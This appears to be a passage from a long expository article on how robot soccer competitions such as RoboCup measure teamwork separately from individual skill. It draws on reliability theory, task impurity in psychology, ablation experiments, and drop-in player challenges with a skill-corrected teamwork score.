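If the skills are correlated, nobody can divide the variance in scores neatly between them. Suppose motor and social skill correlate at 0.5 in the original field, perhaps because good laboratories are good at both. The score then shares 43% of its variance with social skill, up from 6%, but most of that increase comes from social skill's correlation with motor skill. The part of social skill that motor skill doesn't predict accounts for less than 4% of the variance in scores.

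So what a test measures depends on both its rules and who takes it. A claim about how well robot soccer measures social skill is incomplete unless it specifies which teams are competing. How well the game measures that skill can change from year to year, as teams copy each other's software or one of them invents a better kick.

Testing companies face a similar problem when they check whether questions are fair to different groups. Ackerman and Ma explain that a question can work differently for two groups when a test's questions measure different mixtures of abilities and those abilities are distributed differently in each group.

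### Why more matches reduce noise but not contamination

Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. The "true" score is the average an agent would get over endless repetitions of the test. In the example above, this average is m + s, not s alone.

Reliability, in this theory, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. If one match has reliability ρ, the average of k equivalent matches has reliability

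ρₖ = kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Psychometricians call this the Spearman–Brown formula. Suppose luck in a single match has the same variance as the true scores in the original field, 4.25, so that ρ is 0.5.

| Matches | Reliability | Share of variance explained by social skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 5.8% |
| No limit | 1 | 5.9% |

More matches bring the share closer to 5.9% but never above it.

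Making the field more equal raises this ceiling to 80%, but it also shrinks the differences between teams, so luck matters more. A less contaminated test can therefore need far more repetition. With the same amount of luck per match, reaching a reliability of 0.9 takes 9 matches in the original field and 123 in the equalised one.

In RoboCup's 2D league, two games between the same teams can differ significantly, according to *Selecting the Best Player Formation for Corner-Kick Situations Based on Bayes' Estimation* (2016). Budden, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Simulation leagues*, measured the effect on rankings. For each of the 2012 and 2013 competitions, they replayed every pairing of the top eight teams about 1,000 times, then added up how many places each team's official rank was from its rank in the replays.

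The official and replayed rankings differed by a total of 12 places in both years. A random order of eight teams would be off by 21 places on average. In 2012 the official winner, Helios, came second in the replays, and Yushan rose from seventh to third. In 2013 Axiom fell from fourth to last. The official rankings were based on only 20 games in 2012 and 16 in 2013. Budden and colleagues found that a 32-game format in which every team plays every other would have reduced the discrepancy by about two thirds or more.

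Even someone who watches the replays can't tell why a team got its rank. Yushan may have finished third because of its anticipation, its ball control or its set pieces, and another 1,000 games per pairing would not show which.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports checks for both noise and contamination. Only 79% of its individual test results were the same in all three runs, but overall scores from different runs correlated at 0.98 or higher, so averaging removed most of the noise. To test for contamination, the paper compares each pair of AI agents only on tasks that both could solve alone. The agent with the higher overall rank won 294 of the 300 comparisons. This makes it less likely that the ranking merely reflects which agents can do the tasks at all, although one agent may still solve them alone much more easily than another.

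### Crediting individual players

Dividing a team's result among its players adds to the difficulty. In a match between teams of seven, even if each robot has only two abilities, a team's result depends on 14 abilities of its own players as well as those of its opponents. If a move needs one robot to pass well and another to receive well, success rates of 0.9 and 0.3 give a combined rate of 0.27 whichever robot is weaker.

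Changing the line-up helps to divide a team's total score among its players, while more matches with the same team only make the total more precise. Suppose that players contribute fixed amounts that add up, and that A and B together score 5, A and C score 4, and B and C score 3. Then A contributes 3, B contributes 2 and C contributes 1.

This calculation fails if a player's contribution depends on its teammates, which is especially likely for social skills. For example, a robot that anticipates passes very well adds little to a team that never passes.

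Evaluations of AI agents show that a score can rank teams much more reliably than it ranks their individual members. An AI agent usually consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine agent benchmarks. They ranked complete agents very reliably, with reliability coefficients between 0.935 and 0.994, but the coefficients for ranking the language models inside them ranged from 0.148 to 0.841.

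The reason is that some models work better with some scaffolds. Let V be the variance due to lasting differences between models, W the variance due to how well particular models and scaffolds fit together, and n the number of scaffolds. However many tasks a benchmark contains, its reliability for ranking models cannot exceed

V ÷ (V + W/n)

Hardy and colleagues estimated that using infinitely many tasks in a web-browsing benchmark would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing with more scaffolds would help more. By analogy, a tester who wants to rank individual soccer players should average over line-ups, as Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's definition does. Hardy and colleagues also recommend re-estimating reliability whenever the set of competitors changes.

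Another solution is to give everyone the same partner. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes how the international school assessment PISA did this in 2015, when it tested collaborative problem solving with scripted computer agents. The agents behaved the same way for every student taking a given task, so differences between partners could not explain differences in scores. But such a test measures how well someone works with that script. In a pilot study, students scored higher on collaboration with computer agents than with human partners.

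### Task impurity in psychology

Psychologists had the same difficulty measuring executive functions, the mental processes that control other mental processes. Examples are suppressing an automatic response (inhibition), switching between tasks (shifting) and replacing outdated information in memory (updating). Snyder, Miyake and Hankin (2015), in *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology*, call this difficulty the "task-impurity problem" and say it is arguably the most vexing problem in the field.

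A test of an executive function also measures other abilities, because the function needs something to operate on. In the Stroop task, for example, people see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink colour. They must suppress the urge to read the word, but they also have to process colours and speak quickly. Snyder and colleagues divide a score on such a task into four parts: the specific function researchers want to measure, a general executive ability it shares with other functions, non-executive abilities such as speed of speech, and random error. The parts that don't reflect executive function can be larger than those that do.

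Social ability has the same problem, because an agent can anticipate others only while doing something else, such as passing a ball or making a bid.

Snyder and colleagues recommend using several tasks that share the target ability but differ in everything else. In the earlier example, social skill explained 6% of the variance in one test. Averaging 16 such tests would raise its share to 50%, provided that each test also depended on a different, unrelated ability. If the other ability were walking in all 16, the share would stay at 6%. A varied set of robot sports might therefore help very little, while a set that also included card games and negotiation could do better. Statistical methods can isolate what the tasks have in common better than a plain average can.

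Sometimes the tasks have almost nothing in common. *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control* found no satisfactory common factor among its inhibition tasks, with 77–95% of the variance unexplained. *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity* found that four common tasks that researchers typically assume measure inhibition did not all reflect one underlying ability either.

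Task impurity may explain why inhibition tasks correlate weakly, but there may also be no single ability called inhibition. *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control* supports taking the second explanation seriously because tasks for updating and shifting also correlate weakly with one another, yet other studies have extracted common factors from them. If a varied set of social tests correlated just as weakly, researchers would have to ask whether the tests were too impure or whether social intelligence was several abilities rather than one.

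## What decides robot soccer matches

Researchers can find out which ability decides a match by changing one ability, leaving the rest of the team as it is, and replaying the match many times. Simulation makes this easy. UT Austin Villa, a team from the University of Texas at Austin, tested both walking and positioning this way after winning RoboCup's 3D simulation league in 2011.

### The walk that won the 2011 title

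In 2010 UT Austin Villa won four matches, lost five and drew one, scoring 11 goals and conceding 17 (MacAlpine, 2012, *UT Austin Villa 2011*). A year later it won all 24 of its matches, scored 136 goals and conceded none. Every team in the league controlled a simulated copy of the same robot, a 57-centimetre humanoid called the Nao, so the improvement came from software.

Luck has little effect on who wins robot soccer matches. In *Design and Optimization of an Omnidirectional Humanoid Walk*, MacAlpine, Barrett and colleagues (2012) ran the champion team's program against those of all 21 rivals after the competition, playing 100 games against each. The champion won 2,079 of the 2,100 games and drew the other 21. Its smallest average lead was 1.45 goals, against Apollo3D, which had finished third.

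In 2010 the team's robots could walk only in set directions, such as forwards or sideways. The 2011 walk could combine forward, sideways and turning movement in any proportion, which helped a robot follow a moving ball. More than 40 numbers, such as the height and duration of a step, controlled this walk. The developers first set these numbers by hand, which gave a stable but very slow walk. They then used an optimisation program to tune 14 of them. The program tried many sets of values, scored each on tasks that come up in real play, and then tried new sets similar to the best ones.

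MacAlpine and colleagues then gave the champion team other walks and kept everything else the same. Over 100 ten-minute games, the champion team beat a copy of itself with the untuned walk by an average of 8.84 goals, and a copy with the 2010 walk by 6.32. The copy with the 2010 walk lost on average to nine of the other 2011 teams, which suggests it would have finished tenth. The team had finished just outside the top eight in 2010, so without the new walk it would have placed about the same in 2011.

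Top speed was only part of the advantage. An early version of the new walk reached 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.6 for the 2010 walk, but MacAlpine reports that a team using it still won by 2.99 goals per game. The developers had tuned this version only for driving the ball towards the goal, so turning quickly and keeping control of the ball presumably mattered more than straight-line speed.

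### What positioning added

The team also had a system for deciding where players without the ball should stand, which *Positioning to Win* (MacAlpine, Barrera and Stone, 2012) describes and tests. The program first works out a formation from the position of the ball. The player nearest the ball goes to it, the goalkeeper positions itself, and the other seven players share out the seven remaining places. They choose the allocation that makes the longest walk as short as possible. For example, they would choose two walks of 4 metres over walks of 1 and 5 metres. The total distance is greater, but the formation is complete sooner.

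Each player sees only part of the field, so the players may disagree about the best allocation. They take turns broadcasting their proposals and adopt the one with the most votes. In a five-minute test, all nine players agreed 100% of the time with voting and 36% of the time without it.

MacAlpine and colleagues changed parts of this system and played each modified team against the original, again for 100 ten-minute games. The table lists some of these results with those for the walk. Negative numbers mean the modified team lost.

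| Change to the champion team | Average goal difference |
|---|---|
| Untuned walk | −8.84 |
| 2010 walk | −6.32 |
| Players keep to fixed boxes on the field | −1.38 |
| Everyone runs to the ball, without avoiding collisions | −1.10 |
| No communication between players | −0.30 |
| Each player keeps one role for the whole match | −0.19 |
| Everyone runs to the ball, but avoids collisions | +0.09 |
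| Best combination of positioning changes | +0.33 |

(The two sets of experiments used slightly different versions of the team, because the developers had fixed a bug in collision avoidance in between.)

Surprisingly, a team with no formation, in which everyone but the goalkeeper ran to the ball, did as well as the champions. Its lead of 0.09 goals is small enough to be chance. Before the developers fixed the bug, the same strategy had lost by 0.43 goals. According to the researchers, it improved because good collision avoidance turns the crowd around the ball into a cluster that happens to resemble an attacking formation.

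The paper on the walk calls the walk "the crucial component" of the victory, and the paper on positioning calls the positioning system "a key component". The measurements support the first description better. Going back to the previous year's walk worsened the team's results by more than four times as many goals as the worst change to positioning did.

The size of each effect depends on what the researchers replaced the original with, so walking isn't necessarily four times as important as positioning. If all nine players had stood in their own goal, positioning would have looked far more important.

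The walk put the champions several goals ahead of most opponents. Positioning had a smaller effect, but it could decide who won against their closest rival, Apollo3D. Apollo3D had improved since the world championship, and the original version of the champion team now beat it by only 1.05 goals on average. The version with the best positioning won by 2.16 goals, and the version with the fixed boxes lost by 0.82, although all three had the same walk.

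Even the positioning results are weak evidence of whether the robots understood one another. The developers had coordinated the players beforehand, as with the rule "attack on the right", and the players avoided teammates much as they would have avoided a post.

### Why the score hardly reflected other abilities

The walk was so good that other skills hardly mattered. MacAlpine compared a version of the team that could kick with one that only dribbled, and the kicking version lost by 0.15 goals per game. Kicking helped when both versions had the slow, untuned walk. The kicking version then scored eight goals in 100 games, and the dribbling version scored none. The developers had not yet worked out a strategy that used kicks well, so a better strategy might have made kicking useful with the good walk too.

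According to *WrightEagle and UT Austin Villa* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the team's goalkeeper never touched the ball during the 2011 tournament because opponents never had a chance to shoot. The team's perfect defensive record is therefore not evidence that its goalkeeper was good.

The team's lead was also large enough to let it experiment during matches. Peter Stone, who led the team, said in UT Austin News' *UT Austin Villa Wins World RoboCup Championships* (2011) that the developers spent a considerable part of each game testing a passing strategy that they knew would work less well than dribbling. The team still won every match without conceding a goal, so nobody could have detected the weaker strategy from the results alone.

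Stone said that if other teams caught up on walking, "it'll be much more about passing and positioning". But UT Austin Villa won seven of the eight titles from 2011 to 2018, and again conceded no goals in 2018. MacAlpine, Torabi and Stone (2019), in *UT Austin Villa 3D Simulation Soccer Team 2019*, still named low-level control of the humanoid as the league's main challenge. The league's new simulator for 2026 may have made movement more important again.

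### When a better team structure won 34 of 38 games

An earlier experiment in the 2D league seems to point the other way. In the late 1990s, Stone and Manuela Veloso tested how much their team, CMUnited, gained from a flexible structure. Its players could swap positions and shift with the ball, and had planned moves for situations such as corners and kick-offs. The opposing team had rigid positions and no planned moves, but its players otherwise behaved identically and started from the same formation.

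The flexible team won 34 of 38 games, lost one and drew three. It scored 223 goals and conceded 82, an average lead of 3.7 goals per game. When Stone and Veloso tested the two improvements separately, flexible positions gave a lead of 1.8 goals and planned moves gave 2.1, which add up to about the combined lead.

This result is compatible with the one from 2011 because each experiment held constant what the other varied. Stone and Veloso gave both teams the same individual skills, so the teams differed only in structure. Their experiment shows that structure can matter a great deal when teams are otherwise equal. Teams in a real tournament are not equal, and in 2011 they differed so much in walking ability that it probably accounted for most of the variance in scores.

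At the 1997 tournament, Stone and Veloso entered a second team with CMUnited's players but without its flexible structure. This team won its first four matches by a combined 49 goals to 4, then lost 6–0 to CMUnited. The players' individual skills were enough to beat most opponents, and the flexible structure decided the match only when both sides had the same skills.

Winning also depends on different things in the two simulators. The 2D simulator doesn't reproduce how any real robot moves, but Bai and colleagues consider its team strategy realistic. In the 3D league of 2011, few teams could pass well, so most relied on dribbling. A player waiting in open space is useful only if a teammate can get the ball there. MacAlpine and colleagues thought a more spread-out formation might become useful once a team could pass well.

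One of the 3D experiments illustrates how much the value of a team structure depends on the game, even when both games are soccer. The version with fixed boxes used a positioning system similar to Stone and Veloso's flexible one, which had clearly beaten a rigid structure in 2D. In 3D, this version lost by 1.38 goals, the worst result of the positioning systems tested. The opponents were different, so the 2D and 3D margins are not directly comparable. Still, a tester who used the system's results in one simulator to predict its teamwork in the other would have been badly wrong.

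Low-level skill could also decide matches in the 2D league. In 1997 CMUnited lost 6–0 to the eventual champions, AT-Humboldt, whose players sped up the ball by kicking it around themselves several times before shooting. The simulator had no maximum ball speed, so the shots became impossible to stop. Stone and Veloso wrote that no team, however sophisticated its strategy, could beat AT-Humboldt. The organisers introduced a speed limit immediately after the competition.

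### Attempts to make the players equal

A speed limit removes one unfair advantage. Organisers and researchers have also tried to equalise whole bodies, basic skills or reflexes, so that other abilities affect the result more.

RoboCup's Standard Platform League required every team to use the same physical robot, for many years the Nao. This made it essentially a competition between programs, but each team could still write its own program for walking. In the 2011 3D simulation league, all teams also had identical bodies, and the walk still made a difference of more than six goals per game.

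Shared code can make teams equal in basic skills as well as bodies. In the 2D league, most teams adopted the base code that the Helios team had released, but they still seem to have differed in ways that mattered, because Helios stayed at or near the top. RoboCup's *Tournament Champions* lists it in first or second place in 16 of the 17 tournaments from 2009 to 2026. It won eight of them, including four in a row from 2022 to 2025, before YuShan beat it to the title in 2026.

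This dominance has at least two possible explanations. Helios may make better team decisions than its rivals, or it may have kept improving its basic skills beyond those in the code it released. We can't tell which from a list of champions. Teams that adopt the shared code start with the same basic skills, but each can change its copy afterwards.

In video games, researchers have instead handicapped the artificial players. In 2019, DeepMind published a study of agents that learned to play capture the flag in a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to steal the other's flag and carry it home, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their starting point. The agents beat human players, but they also reacted faster and tagged more accurately, so their victories might have had nothing to do with teamwork.

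The DeepMind researchers therefore limited the agents' reaction time and aim to roughly human levels. In one test, the agents saw everything about a quarter of a second late. They still did better than people, and even strong human players won only about a fifth of their games against them. Fast reactions and good aim therefore didn't fully explain the agents' advantage. The rest could have come from working together, but also from finding better routes or keeping track of the flags, which the limits didn't affect.

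### RoboCup in 2025 and 2026

These attempts are now in the past, and the biggest recent change at RoboCup involves real robots. In 2026 the organisers merged the Standard Platform League with the Humanoid League, in which teams could build their own robots. The new Humanoid Soccer League has small, middle and large divisions. At the same time, many teams stopped building robots and bought them from Booster Robotics of Beijing. In Xinhua's *成功卫冕！中国队夺得2026年RoboCup机器人世界杯冠军*, 刘 and 魏 (2026) counted 38 teams with Booster robots, up from five in 2025. Teams using them won all three divisions, according to The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026* (2026).

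Booster Robotics argues that this has changed the focus of the competition. The company told Jiang (2026), in *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title*, that teams used to spend much of their effort on mechanical design and basic motion control, but that leading teams can now concentrate on perception, quick decisions and collaboration between robots.

This is a plausible description of how developers spend their time, though it comes from a company that sells robots. But it doesn't show that collaboration now decides matches. In the 3D league of 2011, all the robots had identical bodies, and one team still dominated because of its walking software. Buying a robot with a working walk narrows the gap between teams further, but teams can still train their own walk, as B-Human, a team from Bremen, did.

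The teams remained very unequal. B-Human won the middle division with 73 goals to 3 in eight matches (RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League, *Results 2026*, 2026). It beat the runners-up, HTWK Robots from Leipzig, 8–1 in the seeding round and 6–0 in the final. The two teams also played the first match between two full teams of eleven humanoids. Both used Booster robots (Smith, *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*, 2026), and B-Human won 4–0 (RoboCup, *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon*, 2026).

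Both teams used robots from the same maker, so B-Human's lead in that match probably came mostly from software. That software includes vision, walking, kicking, individual decisions and teamwork, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed. B-Human was already a twelve-time world champion, according to DFKI's *B-Human wins the RoboCup German Open 2026 in the Humanoid Soccer League* (2026). Its success therefore doesn't depend on one type of robot, but either excellent motion software or excellent teamwork could explain that.

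The large division was similarly one-sided at the top. In 2026, Tsinghua University's team won all seven of its matches, scoring 46 goals and conceding 7, and beat China Agricultural University 6–2 in the final. Global Times' *Chinese teams make historic breakthrough at RoboCup Humanoid League* (2025) reported that Tsinghua had also beaten the same team 5–3 in the 2025 adult-size final. Four of the 22 teams in 2026 played four matches each without scoring. Some of their robots may have chosen good positions and passes, but the score would not reflect that if they rarely got as far as a shot.

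UT Austin Villa, which finished fourth in this division, has described what went wrong in its own matches. Each team had three robots, and Villa used one as a goalkeeper and two as strikers. UT Austin News' *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026* (2026) lists several problems:

- On a field larger than the one at home, the robots had trouble working out where they were and finding the ball.
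- One robot was borrowed and had different cameras and firmware, so the team spent much of the first two days adapting its software.
- The striker took so long to line up a shot that defenders often had time to block it.
- At indirect free kicks, the robot repeatedly tried to pass to a teammate when it had none on the field.

Only the last of these is plainly a failure of teamwork, and a basic one, since the robot didn't check whether it had a teammate. The slow shots are partly a failure to allow for opponents, but lining up faster would also solve the problem. The other two concern perception and equipment. This is one team's account, not an experiment, but it suggests that even a semi-finalist loses chances for reasons that have little to do with understanding other players.

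So the results of 2025 and 2026 don't establish whether movement or teamwork now separates the teams. Differences in hardware probably matter less than they did, at least among teams that bought the same robot. Differences in software clearly matter a lot, but the scores don't separate the effects of walking, perception and teamwork. The shared robots should make it easier to separate them, because two teams with the same model could exchange walking programs and replay their match, as UT Austin Villa did in simulation. Playing enough games would be difficult, since real robots wear out and someone has to pick them up when they fall.

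## Separating teamwork from individual skill in soccer

Exchanging walking programs between teams would show how much walking matters, but it wouldn't give each team a score for teamwork. Since 1998, researchers have tried to get such a score from soccer by disabling players, mixing players from different teams, subtracting an estimate of individual skill and recording how players coordinate during play.

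### Disabled players at RoboCup-98

A team that works well together should adapt when it loses a player. At RoboCup-98 in Paris, the organisers tested this on 13 simulated teams, as Kaminka reports in *The RoboCup-98 Teamwork Evaluation Session* (2000). Each team played four half-games of about five minutes against the same opponent, the AT Humboldt program that had won in 1997. All players played in the first half-game. For the second, the organisers disabled a random outfield player. For the third, they also disabled the player whose loss the opponent's representative expected to hurt the team most, and for the fourth they added the goalkeeper. Disabled players stayed on the field but could not move or communicate. The teams heard about the session only three days in advance and learned the details when it began.

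Kaminka estimated how much each team's goal difference fell per disabled player, using the first half-game as the baseline. A team that adapted perfectly would show no decline. On average the teams got worse, but individual results fluctuated, and Darwin United improved by about 0.9 goals per disabled player. With only one half-game per condition, the trends were not statistically significant.

More games would have reduced the noise, but it would still have been unclear what the decline measured. The 1998 champion, CMUnited, lost about 1.5 goals per disabled player, while CAT Finland, a middling team, lost only 0.4. Yet CMUnited's players were the only ones whose on-screen messages showed that they recognised which teammates were disabled. Either they didn't make good use of this knowledge or the score didn't reflect it. A team that normally wins by a wide margin also has more goals to lose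 than one that is already losing. Conversely, Kaminka points out that very strong players may make up for a missing teammate individually, so a team may show no decline without having adapted.

### Time to agreement

Kaminka suggests measuring teamwork more directly and cites an experiment with ISIS'98, a team from the University of Southern California that finished fourth in 1998. Its players used a general program for teamwork called STEAM. Under STEAM, players commit to a joint plan, and any player who sees that it has succeeded or become pointless tells the others. In *Two Fielded Teams and Two Experts*, Tambe, Kaminka and colleagues compared the team's results with and without these messages over 230 games. They did the same for its predecessor, ISIS'97, in about 60 games.

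| Team and opponent | Average goal difference with messages | Without messages | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIS'97 against Andhill97 | −3.38 | −4.36 | Yes |
| ISIS'97 against CMUnited97 | +3.27 | +1.73 | Yes |
| ISIS'98 against Andhill97 | −1.53 | −2.13 | No |
| ISIS'98 against CMUnited97 | +4.04 | +3.91 | No |

For ISIS'98, the messages had no significant effect on the score. But according to Kaminka, they clearly affected the average time the players took to agree on a tactic, with a significance level beyond 99%. Measuring the process can therefore reveal a difference in coordination that doesn't show up in 230 final scores.

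This is a good reason to measure the process, but the result still matters. STEAM's messages are meant to produce agreement, so it isn't surprising that they sped it up. The scores don't show whether faster agreement made ISIS'98 a better team.

The difference between the two ISIS teams matters just as much for measurement, because the benefit of teamwork depended on the players' individual skill. ISIS'97 players had only a rough idea of where they and the ball were. A defender might not notice that the ball had gone far away, but a teammate that happened to stay at the goal could tell from its known position and inform the others. ISIS'98 players could usually work this out for themselves. The same teamwork program added between 1 and 1.5 goals per game for the players with poor awareness, and no detectable amount for those with better awareness.

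The same kind of experiment should be possible with today's real robots. According to *B-Human '26*, B-Human's players coordinate over a wireless network, and the league lets each team send up to 12,000 messages per match. A tester could vary this limit and record the goals and how long the players take to agree.

Marsella, Adibi and colleagues, in *Experiences acquired in the design of RoboCup teams*, noticed that ISIS players often lacked important skills even when they won. For example, one ISIS team whose players couldn't check for offside beat opponents that did. The researchers concluded that teamwork had made up for the missing skills. They were attributing to teamwork whatever success individual skill didn't seem to explain. Later researchers turned this idea into a calculation, which required games between players not designed to work together.

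### Drop-in games

In a drop-in game, each side consists of players from several teams. This tests ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with unknown teammates without first agreeing on how to coordinate. Mixing players this way avoids the problem that the same developers usually write all the teammates' programs. It also separates a player's results from those of any one team, much as psychologists do by repeatedly reassigning people to new groups.

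MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues (2014), in *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges*, describe the first such games, held in three RoboCup leagues. In the 3D simulation league, ten entrants each supplied two players, and the sides had no goalkeepers so that more goals would be scored. Players could broadcast their own position and the ball's in a standard format. Each entrant's score was its average goal difference over the games it played.

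The competition had only four games, so luck mattered a great deal. When the researchers later played five games for each of the 126 ways to divide the ten entrants into two sides, UT Austin Villa rose from joint seventh place to second.

Even with enough games, the average goal difference depends on individual skill as well as teamwork. MacAlpine and Stone (2017), in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, compared the entrants' ranks in the 3D drop-in games with their ranks in the main competition and found correlations of 0.58 in 2013, 0.79 in 2014 and 0.73 in 2015. They took these as a sign that individual skill may dominate the drop-in results, since a fast player helps any team. But the correlations alone don't prove that skill dominates, because results in the main competition also depend on teamwork, and a good laboratory may be good at both.

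In 2013, WrightEagle won the main 2D competition, and its full team beat UT Austin Villa's by an average of 6.5 goals. But when its players had unfamiliar teammates, WrightEagle came last of nine entrants, with an average goal difference of −6.2 over thousands of replayed games. Perhaps its players relied on teammates behaving as WrightEagle's developers intended, though a software fault could also explain the poor result.

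Another result suggests that a player can do well in drop-in games by relying less on its teammates. In the replays, UT Austin Villa's 3D player had an average goal difference of 0.78, while a version that dribbled and never kicked averaged 1.37. MacAlpine and colleagues reason that the player probably had better individual skills than most of its teammates, so passing to them was likely to hurt the team. Keeping the ball may have been the right choice, but the dribbling version never assessed its teammates and would have kept the ball even if they had been excellent.

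### Human judges

In the league for real Nao robots, there was no time for thousands of games, so the organisers asked people to judge the players' teamwork. Genter, Laue and Stone (2016) describe the judging in *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition*. In 2013, three judges gave each robot between 0 and 10 points and were told to ignore individual skill. In 2014, judges awarded points for useful passes and for receiving a pass, and deducted points when a robot pushed a teammate.

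The judges' rankings and the goal-difference rankings correlated at 0.83 in 2013, with six entrants, but only at 0.36 in 2014, with 23. In 2015, when the organisers replaced goal difference with wins, draws and losses, the correlation was 0.51. Genter and colleagues take the lower figures as evidence that the judges were measuring a separate quality. This is plausible, but unreliable judging would also lower the correlation. They report that judges were often confused about when to award points, and that some had very little time to learn the criteria.

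After the 2015 competition, the five best drop-in players formed a team and played the champions of the main competition. They lost 5–0, and several of them often went for the ball at the same time. Genter and colleagues suggest that their developers had programmed them to be wary of teammates, which worked among weak players but not among good ones. The fifth player had ignored all messages and just looked for the ball and kicked it. A high drop-in score therefore depends on the line-ups the player was in.

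### Subtracting individual skill

MacAlpine and Stone tried to remove the effect of skill from the drop-in results. They predicted how well an agent would do in mixed teams if only skill mattered, then subtracted that prediction from its actual result.

To estimate skill, they let each agent play in a team of copies of itself. Let relSkill(a, b) be the average goal difference when a team consisting only of agent a plays a team consisting only of agent b. For a game between two mixed sides A and B, each with K agents, the predicted goal difference is the average over all pairs of opponents:

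score(A, B) = Σ relSkill(a, b) ÷ K²

To predict agent a's average result, they average this over all possible games among N agents. Most terms then cancel. For every game in which c is a's teammate and d its opponent, there is another in which c and d have changed places, and relSkill(c, d) = −relSkill(d, c). Only the pairs that include a itself remain. In each game there are K of these, and each has a weight of 1 ÷ K². The predicted average goal difference is therefore

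skillAGD(a) = Σ relSkill(a, b) ÷ (K × (N − 1))

where the sum runs over all the other agents b. In other words, an agent that makes up one fifth of a side should contribute one fifth of the average lead that a whole team of its copies would have.

The actual average over all mixed games is dropinAGD(a), and the estimate of teamwork is the difference:

teamworkAGD(a) = dropinAGD(a) − skillAGD(a)

If every possible combination of sides plays equally often, both quantities on the right add up to zero across the agents, and so does teamworkAGD. It therefore only compares an agent with the others. Even if all the agents were excellent teammates, some would get negative scores.

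### A test with planted bad teammates

MacAlpine and Stone tested the measure on agents whose teamwork they knew. They limited the walking speed of one agent from the 3D league to 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the maximum. For each speed they made a normal version and a bad teammate. The normal version goes to the ball only if it is the closest player on its side, and otherwise waits two metres behind the ball. The bad teammate goes to the ball even if an unknown teammate is closer or already there. It behaves normally among copies of itself, so both versions have the same skillAGD.

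For example, a team of the fastest agent, Agent100, beat teams of the four slower ones by averages of 0.24, 0.78, 1.36 and 1.73 goals, or 4.11 in total. The field contained two agents of each speed, and Agent100 should draw with its equally fast counterpart. With N = 10 and K = 5, this gives

skillAGD(Agent100) = 2 × 4.11 ÷ (5 × 9) = 8.22 ÷ 45 ≈ 0.183

The ten agents then played every possible combination of sides ten times, 1,260 games in all.

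| Speed | skillAGD | dropinAGD, normal | dropinAGD, bad teammate | teamworkAGD, normal | teamworkAGD, bad teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.183 | 0.204 | 0.109 | 0.021 | −0.074 |
| 90% | 0.110 | 0.123 | −0.018 | 0.013 | −0.128 |
| 80% | 0.000 | 0.087 | −0.101 | 0.087 | −0.101 |
| 70% | −0.118 | 0.017 | −0.169 | 0.135 | −0.051 |
| 60% | −0.174 | −0.055 | −0.196 | 0.119 | −0.022 |

In the raw results, the fastest bad teammate ranked above three of the five normal agents. After the subtraction, every normal agent ranked above every bad teammate, as a measure of teamwork should show.

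However, the lowest normal agent and the highest bad one are only 0.035 goals apart. When MacAlpine and Stone used just half the games, some averages changed by more than that, in one case by 0.05. The planted fault was also crude. The test shows that the measure can detect players that crowd the ball, but not whether it can detect players that misread a teammate's intentions.

### The bias in favour of weak players

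In the table, the slower agents tend to have higher teamworkAGD, although all the normal agents follow the same rules. This bias grew much larger when MacAlpine and Stone used a wider range of speeds, from 40% to 100%. The slowest agent then got the highest score by far, 0.440, and a bad teammate at 50% speed ranked above three normal agents.

A likely reason is that weaknesses don't add up as the formula assumes. The slowest agent's skillAGD was −0.710, so a whole team of its copies lost by about 3.6 goals on average. A single copy should therefore have worsened a mixed team's result by 0.71 goals, but its actual average was only −0.27. A slow robot does little harm if faster teammates usually reach the ball first, but a team of slow robots has no such teammates. The subtraction counts the goals saved by the faster teammates as good teamwork by the slow one.

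To correct this, MacAlpine and Stone add calibration agents that have identical teamwork but different speeds, so any differences in their teamworkAGD must come from skill. They give each calibration agent an offset that brings its score to 0, then use a curve through these offsets to find the offset for any other agent from its skillAGD. With five calibration agents in the wider field, all the bad teammates again ranked below all the normal agents. The two normal agents that were not used for calibration had corrected scores of 0.020 and −0.024, close to the ideal of 0. The bad teammates' scores ranged from −0.125 to −0.196.

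### Applying the correction to the 2015 entrants

MacAlpine and Stone then applied the method to the ten programs entered in the 2015 drop-in challenge and five calibration agents. Fifteen agents can form 378,378 pairs of sides, so they played 1,000 games and predicted the results of the rest. Their model gives each agent a strength and adds a term for each pair of teammates and each pair of opponents.

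| Entrant | skillAGD | teamworkAGD | Offset | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTAustinVilla | 0.932 | 0.246 | 0.129 | 0.375 |
| FCPortugal | 0.384 | −0.122 | 0.267 | 0.145 |
| magmaOffenburg | 0.038 | −0.085 | 0.139 | 0.054 |
| BahiaRT | 0.328 | −0.357 | 0.260 | −0.097 |
| RoboCanes | 0.178 | −0.377 | 0.216 | −0.161 |
| FUT-K | 0.520 | −0.491 | 0.263 | −0.228 |
| Apollo3D | −0.533 | 0.027 | −0.465 | −0.438 |
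| HfutEngine3D | −1.124 | 0.654 | −1.100 | −0.446 |
| CIT3D | −0.574 | −0.015 | −0.519 | −0.534 |
| Nexus3D | −0.676 | −0.087 | −0.653 | −0.740 |

HfutEngine3D, the least skilled entrant, had the best teamwork score before the correction (+0.654) and the third-worst after it (−0.446). UT Austin Villa, the researchers' own entrant, scored high after the correction, which fits what they know about the programs. It deliberately avoids running into teammates, whereas most of the low scorers got in their teammates' way when going to the ball.

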